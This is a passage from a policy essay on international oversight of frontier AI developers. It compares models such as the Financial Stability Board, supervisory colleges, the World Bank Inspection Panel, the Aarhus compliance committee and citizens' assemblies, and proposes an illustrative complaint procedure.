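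The greatest difficulty in copying the IAEA is who would be inspected. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and companies that run nuclear plants admit inspectors because their governments require it. An AI agency would depend on home governments in the same way. If the United States and China claimed the exemption they have for nuclear weapons, the model would lose most of its value, because almost no frontier developers would be left to inspect. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, still have Japan, Germany, Canada and many other countries to visit.

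The Security Council could not help either, because the United States, China, Britain and France each have a veto and could block action over their own developers. The sanctions clause in the Iran deal avoided this problem, but only because the permanent members had agreed to it in advance.

Chips give outsiders a little leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch prime minister signed the September statement. But the Netherlands seems unlikely to cut off American chip supplies to force OpenAI to admit inspectors. The chip agreement would work better on countries that hope to build a frontier AI industry than on the two that already have one.

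AI also changes much faster. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within a fairly narrow range, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg for decades. A computing threshold has no such stability. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to reach the same capability. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would then take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7\times10^{24}$$

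in 2029, below both the American and the European thresholds. The agency's board would have to lower the limit every year, and each time more companies would have a reason to lobby against it. The IAEA took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol, and some important states still haven't accepted it.

Argentina and Brazil offer a more promising precedent for two rivals. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country examine the other's facilities, alongside checks by the IAEA. The United States and China distrust each other far more, but letting each other visit one data centre would be a smaller concession than opening their companies to 180 governments. The other governments and their voters would then depend on what the two powers chose to share.

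Of the three functions in the September statement, convening states would be the easiest to start with, because it needs no right of entry. The Security Council met 64 days after OpenAI told the public about its agents, and only because France, which held the presidency that month, put AI on the agenda. States could agree now to meet within a week of certain events, such as an AI system breaking into a government network, and to require the developer's home government to explain what it knows. That government could still refuse to answer, but it would have to do so in front of the other states. A list of events would also be easier to agree on than a measure of capability. Canada, one of the signatories, has proposed a similar but looser body, modelled on the one that coordinates financial regulators.

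## The Financial Stability Board and the proposed Technology Stability Board

Canada's model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created in April 2009, during the financial crisis. It succeeded a smaller forum that the G7 countries had set up ten years earlier. It has no inspectors and no founding treaty, and it has been a non-profit association under Swiss law since January 2013 (Financial Stability Board, 2018). Under the *FSB Procedural Guidelines* (2021), the board's decisions create no legal rights or obligations.

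The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, plus ten international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Larger economies get more seats, so the United States has three and Singapore has one. The members decide by consensus. A few dozen staff in Basel, many on loan from the members, prepare the work. About 70 other jurisdictions, including Barbados, belong to six regional groups, described in the FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)*. These jurisdictions can comment on the FSB's plans and raise concerns but have no vote.

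Members of the Financial Stability Board promise to follow international financial standards and to let officials from other members review their compliance. Under the *FSB Charter*, the board also reports periodically on whether members keep these promises. In November 2026, for example, it recommended that Turkey strengthen its crypto-asset rules. Nobody can force Turkey to do so, but investors and foreign regulators can read the recommendation and judge for themselves.

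### From a G20 request to national law

After the bank rescues of 2008, the G20 wanted shareholders and bondholders, instead of taxpayers, to pay next time. Each bank therefore needs enough shareholders' capital and long-term debt for the authorities to cancel or turn into shares when the bank fails. Regulators call this capital and debt total loss-absorbing capacity.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | G20 leaders ask the FSB for proposals by the end of 2014 |
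| November 2014 | The FSB publishes a draft for comment |
| November 2015 | It publishes the final standard, and G20 leaders endorse it |
| December 2016 | The US Federal Reserve adopts its rule |
| January 2019 | The first minimum takes effect, and the American rule applies |
| June 2019 | The EU's law takes effect, almost six months late |
| October 2021 | China adopts its rules |
| January 2022 | The higher, final minimum takes effect outside emerging markets |
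| January 2025 | The first minimum applies to China's largest banks |
| January 2028 | The final minimum applies to them |

The final minimum for a bank is

$$\max(0.18\,R,\ 0.0675\,E),$$

where $R$ is its risk-weighted assets and $E$ its total exposure, roughly everything it has lent, invested or committed without adjusting for risk. A bank with $R$ of €500 billion and $E$ of €1,400 billion would need €90 billion under the first test and €94.5 billion under the second, so it must have €94.5 billion.

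Compliance was good for a standard that nobody could enforce. The rules covered only about thirty banks, and their home governments had recently seen how much bank rescues cost. The members also made the standard easier to accept. The 2014 draft would have initially exempted banks from emerging markets, and the final version gave them six more years to comply than other banks, so China's later dates meet the standard.

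Countries that adopted the rule did not always use it. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan to impose losses on its bondholders and keep the bank going, but they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. They cancelled about 16 billion francs of one type of bond but left a larger stock of loss-absorbing debt untouched. A peer review of AI rules could similarly confirm that a government has the power to delay a dangerous model, but not that it would use that power against a company it valued.

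### Colleges of supervisors

The FSB deals with rules for whole countries. To share information about a single bank, regulators use **colleges of supervisors**, which G20 leaders asked for in November 2008 for all major cross-border financial institutions. The bank's home authority chairs the college and invites the host authorities of countries where the bank has important business. The home authority explains how it rates the bank's risks, and the hosts report their findings on the local branches and subsidiaries. Colleges are often split into a small core group for the most important hosts and a larger group for the rest, so a country can be heavily exposed to a bank and still get only the less detailed briefing.

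Under the international guidelines, a college does not make decisions for its members. EU law goes further and requires college members to seek joint decisions on a bank's capital. Elsewhere, each authority uses its own powers.

Cooperation can also break down when it becomes expensive. In late September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into rescuing Fortis, a bank active in all three countries. Within a week, the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts. The regulators knew each other well, but each government had its own taxpayers to protect.

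A college for OpenAI could still have helped Australia. If American law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours, the home authority could have passed the report on, and Australia could have known nearly four weeks sooner. But the college would have depended on that reporting duty, because the home authority could not have shared a report it never received.

### Who answers for an agreed standard

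Defenders of the FSB say it takes no power away from voters. Each member answers to its own government or parliament, and a standard has no legal force until national authorities adopt it. Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, complained that the Federal Reserve was negotiating with "global bureaucrats in foreign lands". Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, defended American participation in 2017, replying that such agreements are not binding and that the Federal Reserve asks the American public for comments before it adopts a rule.

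The history of the loss-absorbing rule partly supports both of them. In Europe, Parliament and the member states debated the law for two and a half years. In the United States, Congress never voted on the rule, because the Federal Reserve already had the power to adopt it. The Federal Reserve published its proposal ten days before the FSB published the final standard, which American officials had helped to write. People could comment on the American details, but by then the main bargain was largely complete. A parliament that wants a lower minimum at that stage has to break its own government's promise.

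In 2018, Congress partly remedied this problem for insurance by requiring American negotiators to study the likely effects of an international capital standard for insurers and report to Congress before agreeing to the final text. Elected politicians can then object while the text can still change. An AI board could easily copy this by having ministers appear before a parliamentary committee after the first draft and again before the final vote.

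The FSB also consults the public. At an online event on 7 July 2026 about the FSB's draft advice on how banks should adopt AI, Federal Reserve vice chair Bowman (2026) promised in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that staff would consider comments. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the October version dropped the July draft's advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warned that AI agents do not reason like humans. It isn't clear whether comments caused the change, but the draft was still open to correction. Banks and technology companies are much more likely than ordinary customers to take part in such consultations.

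The argument that members are accountable at home doesn't work for most countries, because 170 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat of their own, though the EU indirectly represents some of them. The New Rules for Global Finance Coalition's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* proposed that the FSB should have to reply to the regional groups' recommendations, and that the groups' co-chairs from non-member countries should become full members. It also proposed opening membership to nearly all countries in the longer term. A duty to reply would add little burden, but universal membership would make consensus much harder. Even with 25 jurisdictions, the loss-absorbing standard took more than two years to agree.

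### Canada's proposal

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, while it wrote the loss-absorbing standard. In mid-September 2026 he said it would make sense to create a similar board for AI safety, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, had earlier proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on the same model.

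Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do. The FSB has never done anything comparable, since it doesn't examine individual banks or approve their products. Such testing would require examiners, secure computers and access to unreleased models, and someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails.

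Carney has described a smaller task, much closer to what the FSB does. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18 November, he said governments should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, as NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports.

No other government appears to have publicly committed to joining the board. Narcity reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has said Europe will work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and security, which would be similar to the board's work. Canada and China agreed in November to cooperate more closely on AI governance. But the Canadian account of the meeting mentioned no coordinating body or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

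The United States is the main obstacle. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN on 22 September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and the other main financial centres were members of the FSB from the beginning. An AI board without the United States, where most leading developers are based, could write standards but would have little influence over whether the US government applied them.

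Even Canada's ambitions are a little unclear. Asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in safer AI research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, he told reporters that "we need to set something up very quickly". He did not directly answer whether the board would exist or was still theoretical, saying only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News (2026). On that date, the board had no announced members, charter, budget or start date.

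### The British route through the G20

Britain may do more than Canada to set such a board's agenda, because it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pointed to the small working groups that the G20 formed in the 2008 crisis, which agreed principles for each country to apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). He wants leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would cover human control of AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent expert assessment, and benefits for the public (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)).

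Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and current chair of the FSB, has made similar arguments. In August he warned G20 finance ministers that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models (Erkul Dayanc, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*, 2026). In November he called for more international cooperation on testing them (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). The FSB could examine how frontier AI affects banks, but its mandate doesn't extend to hospitals or power grids.

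The FSB's usual pace would be far too slow. Its loss-absorbing standard took 26 months from the leaders' request to the final text and 64 months to the first deadline. At that pace, a similar request from the Manchester summit would produce a final text in January 2030 and a first deadline in March 2033. Governments could agree on a common form and deadline for incident reports much sooner, since several laws already require such reports. They wouldn't have to wait for standards on dangerous capabilities, which are hard to write.

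*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former G20 negotiator, cites the International Energy Agency as a precedent for quick action. Governments created the agency soon after the 1973 oil shock. The article also shows the risk of relying on voluntary agreements. Countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax in 2021, but Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office.

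In *A Medium Term 5–10 Year Vision for the Financial Stability Board*, the legal scholar Scott (2023) suggests that the FSB keep a detailed public database comparing its members' main rules. A similar database of AI rules would be an excellent first project for an AI board. A Kenyan member of parliament could look up the deadlines that California and New York set for reporting incidents, and ask why Kenya doesn't require reports.

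### The network of AI institutes

Governments already have a body for comparing how they test AI. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The department says the new name reflects the network's priorities. The name also made the network look more like a scientific club, which probably helped keep a sceptical American government in it.

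The network has run three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method could change the scores |
| Early 2025 | Members tested two openly available models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts on topics such as crime and privacy | Safeguards varied between languages, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones |
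| July 2025 | Members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking ability | Settings such as how long an agent may work affected the results |

These exercises were mainly about the tests themselves, which was useful because a British finding means little to Japan if the same test would have given a different result in Tokyo. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's cooperation. The exercises didn't show whether ten institutes could jointly examine an unreleased model from a company that wanted to limit what they saw.

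Smaller groups have done that. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software-engineering abilities before release. Both companies took part voluntarily. The two institutes, which had experienced staff, got deeper access than the whole network has had, but people in the other eight jurisdictions had to rely on what those institutes chose to publish.

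The network can't require a developer to hand over a model or fix one, and it can't punish a member that does nothing. Most of its members lack those powers at home too, though the EU's AI Office is the clearest exception. They also have little money. On 3 December Solomon gave the Canadian institute $2 million for cybersecurity research, which would pay for a small team.

If the board Canada wants is created, leaving the testing to these institutes would be most sensible. The board could agree what a proper test includes, review whether each member's institute can carry one out, and publish its findings. It would then be much more like the FSB than like the organisation Solomon described in September.

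### Relying on another country's assurance

Good tests become more valuable if governments can rely on each other's results. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, the report of a 2024 expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends a law under which Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where possible, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. The law would apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain.

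This would spare Britain from repeating every examination and keep the final decision with British ministers. Members of parliament couldn't question the foreign examiners, but they could ask the minister why she had trusted them.

A reasonable test for a "credible" assurance would require the foreign authority to be able to compel access, to have examined the version that British people will use, to hand over its methods and results, and to be obliged to report later changes to the model. Almost no authority would pass in December 2026. CAISI can't compel access, and the AI Office, which can, hasn't announced that it has evaluated a model. Under a British law of this kind, few foreign assurances would therefore count at first, and Britain's own institute would have to do most of the evaluations.

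The law could still encourage better oversight abroad. If passing a proper examination at home exempted a developer from a second one in Britain, the developer would have some reason to want a competent home authority. That incentive is weaker than a ban on sales, but Britain could offer it without American consent.

### What members may tell one another

Colleges of bank supervisors work because the law protects the information their members exchange. In Britain, an official who improperly discloses confidential information about a bank can go to prison, but the law allows disclosure to foreign regulators for their work. EU law lets supervisors share such information with an authority outside the EU only if that authority guarantees equivalent secrecy. If the information came from another member state, that state must also agree.

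AI overseers have fewer arrangements for sharing confidential information across borders than financial regulators do. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once they have agreed on adequate protection for it. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets commits a crime unless the law authorises the disclosure. CAISI and its British counterpart also receive much of their information under voluntary agreements, so what they can pass on depends partly on what the developer agreed to. If they shared more, the developer could refuse to cooperate next time.

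Members could freely exchange test methods, results for openly available models and descriptions of their own laws. To share unpublished results about a commercial model, they would need the developer's consent or a law that permits sharing. Model weights and working attack methods should rarely leave the place where examiners study them, and other governments seldom need them to judge a finding.

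Any agreement should include a separate rule for incidents. The rule should let a government warn the organisations whose systems an agent has entered, and tell its parliament that the breach happened, without asking the developer or the home authority for permission. If college secrecy had covered the Medicare breach, Australian officials might have learned about it in August and then been unable to tell parliament.

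## Complaint panels and citizens' assemblies: the public's direct access to international bodies

International bodies mostly hear from governments, which leaves out anyone whose government ignores or caused a problem. A few bodies let people start a case themselves. The World Bank has had an independent complaints panel since 1993, and anyone can report a state to the committee that monitors the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights. Citizens' assemblies offer another kind of access, in which organisers choose people by lot and ask their advice, usually before officials decide. In Bovens's terms, this is consultation rather than accountability.

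### A dam on the Narmada

In 1985 the World Bank began lending to India for the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals on the Narmada River. University of Kassel's *Origin and Tasks* puts the Bank's contribution at $280 million and reports opponents' estimate that the projects would displace 300,000 people, most of them indigenous, without adequate compensation. The Indian government was the borrower, so these people could hardly ask it to complain to the Bank for them.

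A protest movement, Narmada Bachao Andolan, won so much support abroad that in 1991 the Bank set up its first independent review commission. The commission reported in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules and should withdraw. The Bank hesitated, and full-page advertisements against the dam appeared in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for American contributions to the Bank, made clear that further money depended on reform.

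In September 1993 the World Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, created the Inspection Panel. Eveline Herfkens, the Dutch director at the time, recalled in the Panel's *25th Anniversary Book* (2018) that there was "no way to avoid" it after Narmada. Indian villagers gained a way to complain directly to the Bank partly because a legislature they didn't elect controlled some of its funding.

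### From a complaint to the Bank's board

The World Bank (2025) sets out the procedure in the Panel's current rules:

1. Two or more people in the borrowing country, or their representative, write to the Panel. They must claim that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed or will probably harm them. They must also have raised the problem with the Bank's management first.
2. Management has 21 business days to respond.
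3. The Panel has another 21 to decide whether the complaint qualifies and whether to recommend an investigation.
4. The executive directors authorise a recommended investigation without judging the merits. They may discuss only technical points, such as whether the complaint came too late.
5. The complainants and the borrower have up to 30 business days to choose mediation instead.
6. If they don't, the Panel investigates. It can see all relevant Bank records and question staff, but needs the borrower's consent to visit the country.
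7. Within six weeks of receiving the findings, management proposes an action plan, which the directors must approve.

The deadlines before an investigation add up to 72 business days, or more than fourteen weeks, plus whatever time the directors take.

The Panel is well protected against capture. Its three members serve a single five-year term, and the directors can remove them only for cause. Former Bank staff must wait two years before joining, and members can't work for the World Bank Group afterwards.

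By May 2026 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Inter Press Service, 2026). In 2018 the total was 128 and the Panel was conducting its 36th investigation, a little over one for every four complaints (Devex, *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*). The Panel has since received about seven new complaints a year. In April 2026 the Bank's directors approved an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate a forest emissions project in Indonesia (Inspection Panel, *News*).

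Seven complaints a year is very few for a lender of the Bank's size. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) notes that borrowers don't have to tell people that the Panel exists, and that its admission rules are stricter than those of comparable development banks. Many complainants also have limited literacy or no computer. The low number is therefore poor evidence that the Bank's projects rarely hurt anyone.

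### A road in western Uganda

Bradlow and Hunter, who helped establish the Panel, count a case about a Ugandan road project among its successes. The Bank was paying to improve a road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal. Villagers complained to the Panel that construction workers had sexually abused girls, and that the works had damaged homes and made the road dangerous.

The Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015, before the Panel had completed an investigation. The Panel's report the following year found that the Bank had supervised the project badly and had not properly assessed the effects of a large construction workforce moving into poor villages. The Bank funded help for the girls and later tightened its rules on sexual abuse by contractors' workers. Those rules also apply to projects in other countries.

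The complaint therefore had an effect before the Panel reached a formal finding. But cancelling a loan is a blunt remedy, because the Bank also loses much of its influence over how the government finishes the road.

### Facts for the Panel, remedies for the board

The Panel decides whether the Bank broke its rules, but it can't recommend what to do about it. Most comparable development banks let their complaint bodies make such recommendations. At the World Bank, the managers responsible for the failure write the action plan. The Panel may tell the directors whether management consulted the affected people properly, but it normally can't comment on the rest of the plan. One complainant told the World Bank Group Task Force that the plan in their case did not resolve the community's most important concerns.

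In riskier cases, the Panel has been able since 2020 to propose checking whether management carries out its action plan. Management also reports on its progress twice a year, and the Panel publishes these reports, including the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025).

The Bank's board can also reject factual findings. A sister body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector investments. In 2026 the board overruled the ombudsman's finding in a case about Cambodian microfinance lenders. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) calls the decision unprecedented. The ombudsman's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned over the decision, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC’s Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with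 Independent Accountability* (2026). Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) demands that the board explain itself and that an action plan be drawn up with the Cambodian complainants.

All three criticisms come from campaigners, and the board may have had reasons that they don't accept. But overruling a finding does more damage than approving a weak remedy. When the board accepts the findings but does little about them, outsiders can point out that the remedy falls short. Complainants gain little from an independent investigator if the board can overrule the findings too.

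The board approved a merger of the Panel, the mediation service and the ombudsman on 8 June 2026. The new body will report directly to the board, and the existing ones will continue under their present rules until it is ready (World Bank, 2026). The Bank promises not to weaken the existing bodies' powers but has not yet written the new rules. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) objects that the task force's final report became public only after the vote. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted to keep a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist pressure from management better than one director. They are probably right, and the ombudsman's resignation strengthens their case.

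### Complaining about any state: the Aarhus committee

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. More than 45 states and the EU belong to it. Its Compliance Committee consists of nine independent experts, and environmental groups as well as governments can nominate them.

Any person or organisation can complain that a member has broken the treaty. Complainants don't need to be citizens of that country or to have suffered harm themselves, although the committee considers whether they could first have gone to a national court. The accused government has up to five months to reply. The committee then discusses the case in public and sends its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, where the governments normally decide by consensus whether to endorse them.

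In December 2008 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained about the EU in case C/2008/32. It mainly challenged the test for access to the EU courts, which was so narrow that almost no environmental group could meet it. The same test would stop the Lisbon nurse from challenging a lenient AI Office.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | ClientEarth complains |
| April 2011 | The committee warns that the EU will breach the treaty if its courts don't change course, and waits for pending cases |
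| January 2015 | The Court of Justice upholds the EU's narrow rules |
| March 2017 | The committee finds that the EU has broken the treaty |
| September 2017 | The EU opposes endorsement, and the parties postpone their decision for four years |
| October 2020 | The Commission proposes a change in the law |
| October 2021 | The EU adopts Regulation 2021/1767, and the parties endorse the finding |

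The change took 12 years and 10 months, including more than eight years before the committee finished its work. Environmental groups can now ask an EU institution to review many more of its decisions, and can challenge an unsatisfactory answer in the EU courts. Since April 2023, other people have also been able to ask for a review. They must either show that a decision affects their rights in a particular way or gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. The new law still excluded decisions on state aid.

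The committee achieved this without the power to fine anyone, but the party involved cared about its reputation for respecting international law. In October 2021 the parties decided to suspend Belarus's rights under the treaty unless it reversed the closure of an environmental group called Ecohome, but Belarus let the deadline pass and left the treaty a year later.

A similar committee for AI could hear a complaint from someone in Lima about how the United States supervises OpenAI, but only if the United States had joined the agreement that created it. The United States was eligible to join the Aarhus Convention but never signed it.

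### Choosing a public by lot

Complaints work best when somebody has broken a rule, but they can't settle how much risk from AI people should accept in return for better medicines. Citizens' assemblies try to answer questions like that without an election.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly start by inviting people at random. Most refuse, and those who accept tend to be better educated than the rest, so the organisers hold a second lottery among the volunteers with quotas for characteristics such as age, region and education. This method is called stratification. Suppose 10,000 invitations produce 400 volunteers, 280 of whom have degrees, in a population where 40 per cent of people do. To fill 100 seats, the organisers draw 40 of the 280 graduates and 60 of the other 120 volunteers. The assembly then matches the population on education, but stratification can't correct for whatever made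 those 120 people volunteer when most others without degrees refused.

Members then spend several days questioning experts and campaigners and discussing the evidence in small groups, often with trained moderators. Finally they write and vote on recommendations. Unlike a poll, an assembly is meant to show what people would think about a subject after studying it.

Several such exercises have crossed borders or dealt with digital technology.

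| Exercise | Participants | Main result | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | A declaration presented at the UN climate summit in Glasgow | Governments had no duty to answer it |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–22 | 800 people in four panels, alongside politicians | 49 proposals, some needing treaty change | The European Parliament asked for a treaty convention, but the governments didn't call one |
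| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people | A call for a global AI body that includes citizens | The panel met outside the government's AI summit, which owed it no reply |
| European panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | About 150 people | 23 recommendations | The Commission drew on them for its strategy that July |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Majorities accepted chatbots that use past conversations if users know about it | Meta decided what to do with the results |
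| European panel on the EU budget, 2025 | About 150 people | Spending priorities, delivered in May | The Commission published its budget proposal in July |

The budget panel probably came too late to change much, because the Commission had only two months left to finish a plan worth almost €2 trillion.

Public bodies can afford citizens' assemblies. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly of 108 people in 2020, cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. A global assembly would cost more because of interpreters and travel, but still only a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

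### Whether an assembly can speak for anyone

A hundred people can't represent eight billion in any detail. If organisers drew them in proportion to population, with no national quotas, the chance that none came from Peru would be about

$$(1-0.0042)^{100} \approx 66\%.$$

A Peruvian would have little reason to see such an assembly as her own. Its defenders fairly reply that members don't represent countries and that parliaments also contain few poor people, but neither point makes a global assembly a substitute for Peru's government. Organisers can at least stop AI enthusiasts or opponents from taking over by setting quotas for how worried members are about AI, as Climate Assembly UK did for climate change.

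Organisers also control the agenda. Meta asked people how chatbots should behave, but not whether an outside body should be able to stop their release. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a good remedy. Since 2019, a council of 24 randomly selected citizens has chosen the subjects for the region's assemblies.

Politicians can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. In Ostbelgien, the regional parliament has to discuss them with the assembly and explain why it rejects any of them. Assemblies could instead be given the power to decide, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they never chose. Voters can't remove an assembly member for a bad decision. For AI, it makes more sense for an assembly to recommend how much risk to accept and for elected politicians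 to be required to respond in public.

### An illustrative complaint about an AI overseer

Suppose several countries, including the United States, supervise frontier developers through a joint body like the one described in the section on bank supervision. The procedure below, which is invented, would handle complaints about that body, unlike the complaint tools under the EU's AI Act, which mostly cover companies.

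| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who may file | Any two people, anywhere, whom a supervised model has harmed or plausibly threatens, or an organisation acting for them |
| Ground | The overseer broke one of its own published rules |
| Who investigates | Three panel members with a single six-year term, who can't work for the overseer or a developer for three years before or after |
| What they can see | All the overseer's files and staff, with special handling for model weights and working attack methods |
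| Public answer | Within 90 days of the complaint |
| Elected response | One legislative committee in the developer's home country and one in a member country that the complainants choose must each hold a hearing and publish a reply within another 60 days |

Suppose the overseer's rules required it to ask a developer, within 14 days of a serious incident becoming public, to search its records for other serious incidents. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, so the deadline would have been 4 August. If the overseer missed it, a group of Australian patients could file a complaint on 1 October. The panel would decide by 15 October whether the complaint was eligible, receive the overseer's files by 29 October and publish its answer by 30 December. The committees would have until 28 February 2027 to reply.

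The panel might find that a question sent on time could have revealed the Medicare breach by 12 August, when OpenAI had it on record. Services Australia could then have learned of it 29 days earlier. A finding in December couldn't undo that delay, but it could change how the overseer responded to the next incident. If the panel saw a continuing danger, it should also be able to warn the member governments immediately instead of waiting until day 90.

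Secrecy is easier to manage in a complaint panel's review than in an examination of the developer, because the panel judges only what officials did. It would read confidential files in the overseer's secure rooms and rarely need a model's weights. If a case depended on a working attack method, one member with security clearance could study the method and tell the others whether the officials' conclusion was reasonable.

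The published answer could leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it would always have to state which rule was at issue, when the overseer learned of the problem and what the overseer did next. The developer could ask for deletions during the last week, but the panel would decide, because a developer with the final say could hide the overseer's mistakes along with its own secrets.

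Patients would find it harder to learn that something went wrong than villagers who can see a dam, because an official's failure to send a letter isn't visible from outside. The overseer would therefore need to publish a simple log of when it learned of each incident, when it questioned the developer and when it received an answer. Without the log, most complaints would have to come from whistleblowers.

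The panel might also receive thousands of complaints. It could quickly pass those about bad chatbot answers to national authorities and combine any others that concern the same mistake.

The last step would be the hardest to guarantee. A treaty can't realistically force Congress to hold a useful hearing, and a majority friendly to the overseer could ask only easy questions. That is why a second committee would also be involved. A Peruvian complainant, for example, could choose the Canadian one. Canadian members of parliament wouldn't depend on her vote, but they could use the panel's findings to question Canada's representative on the overseer's board in public.
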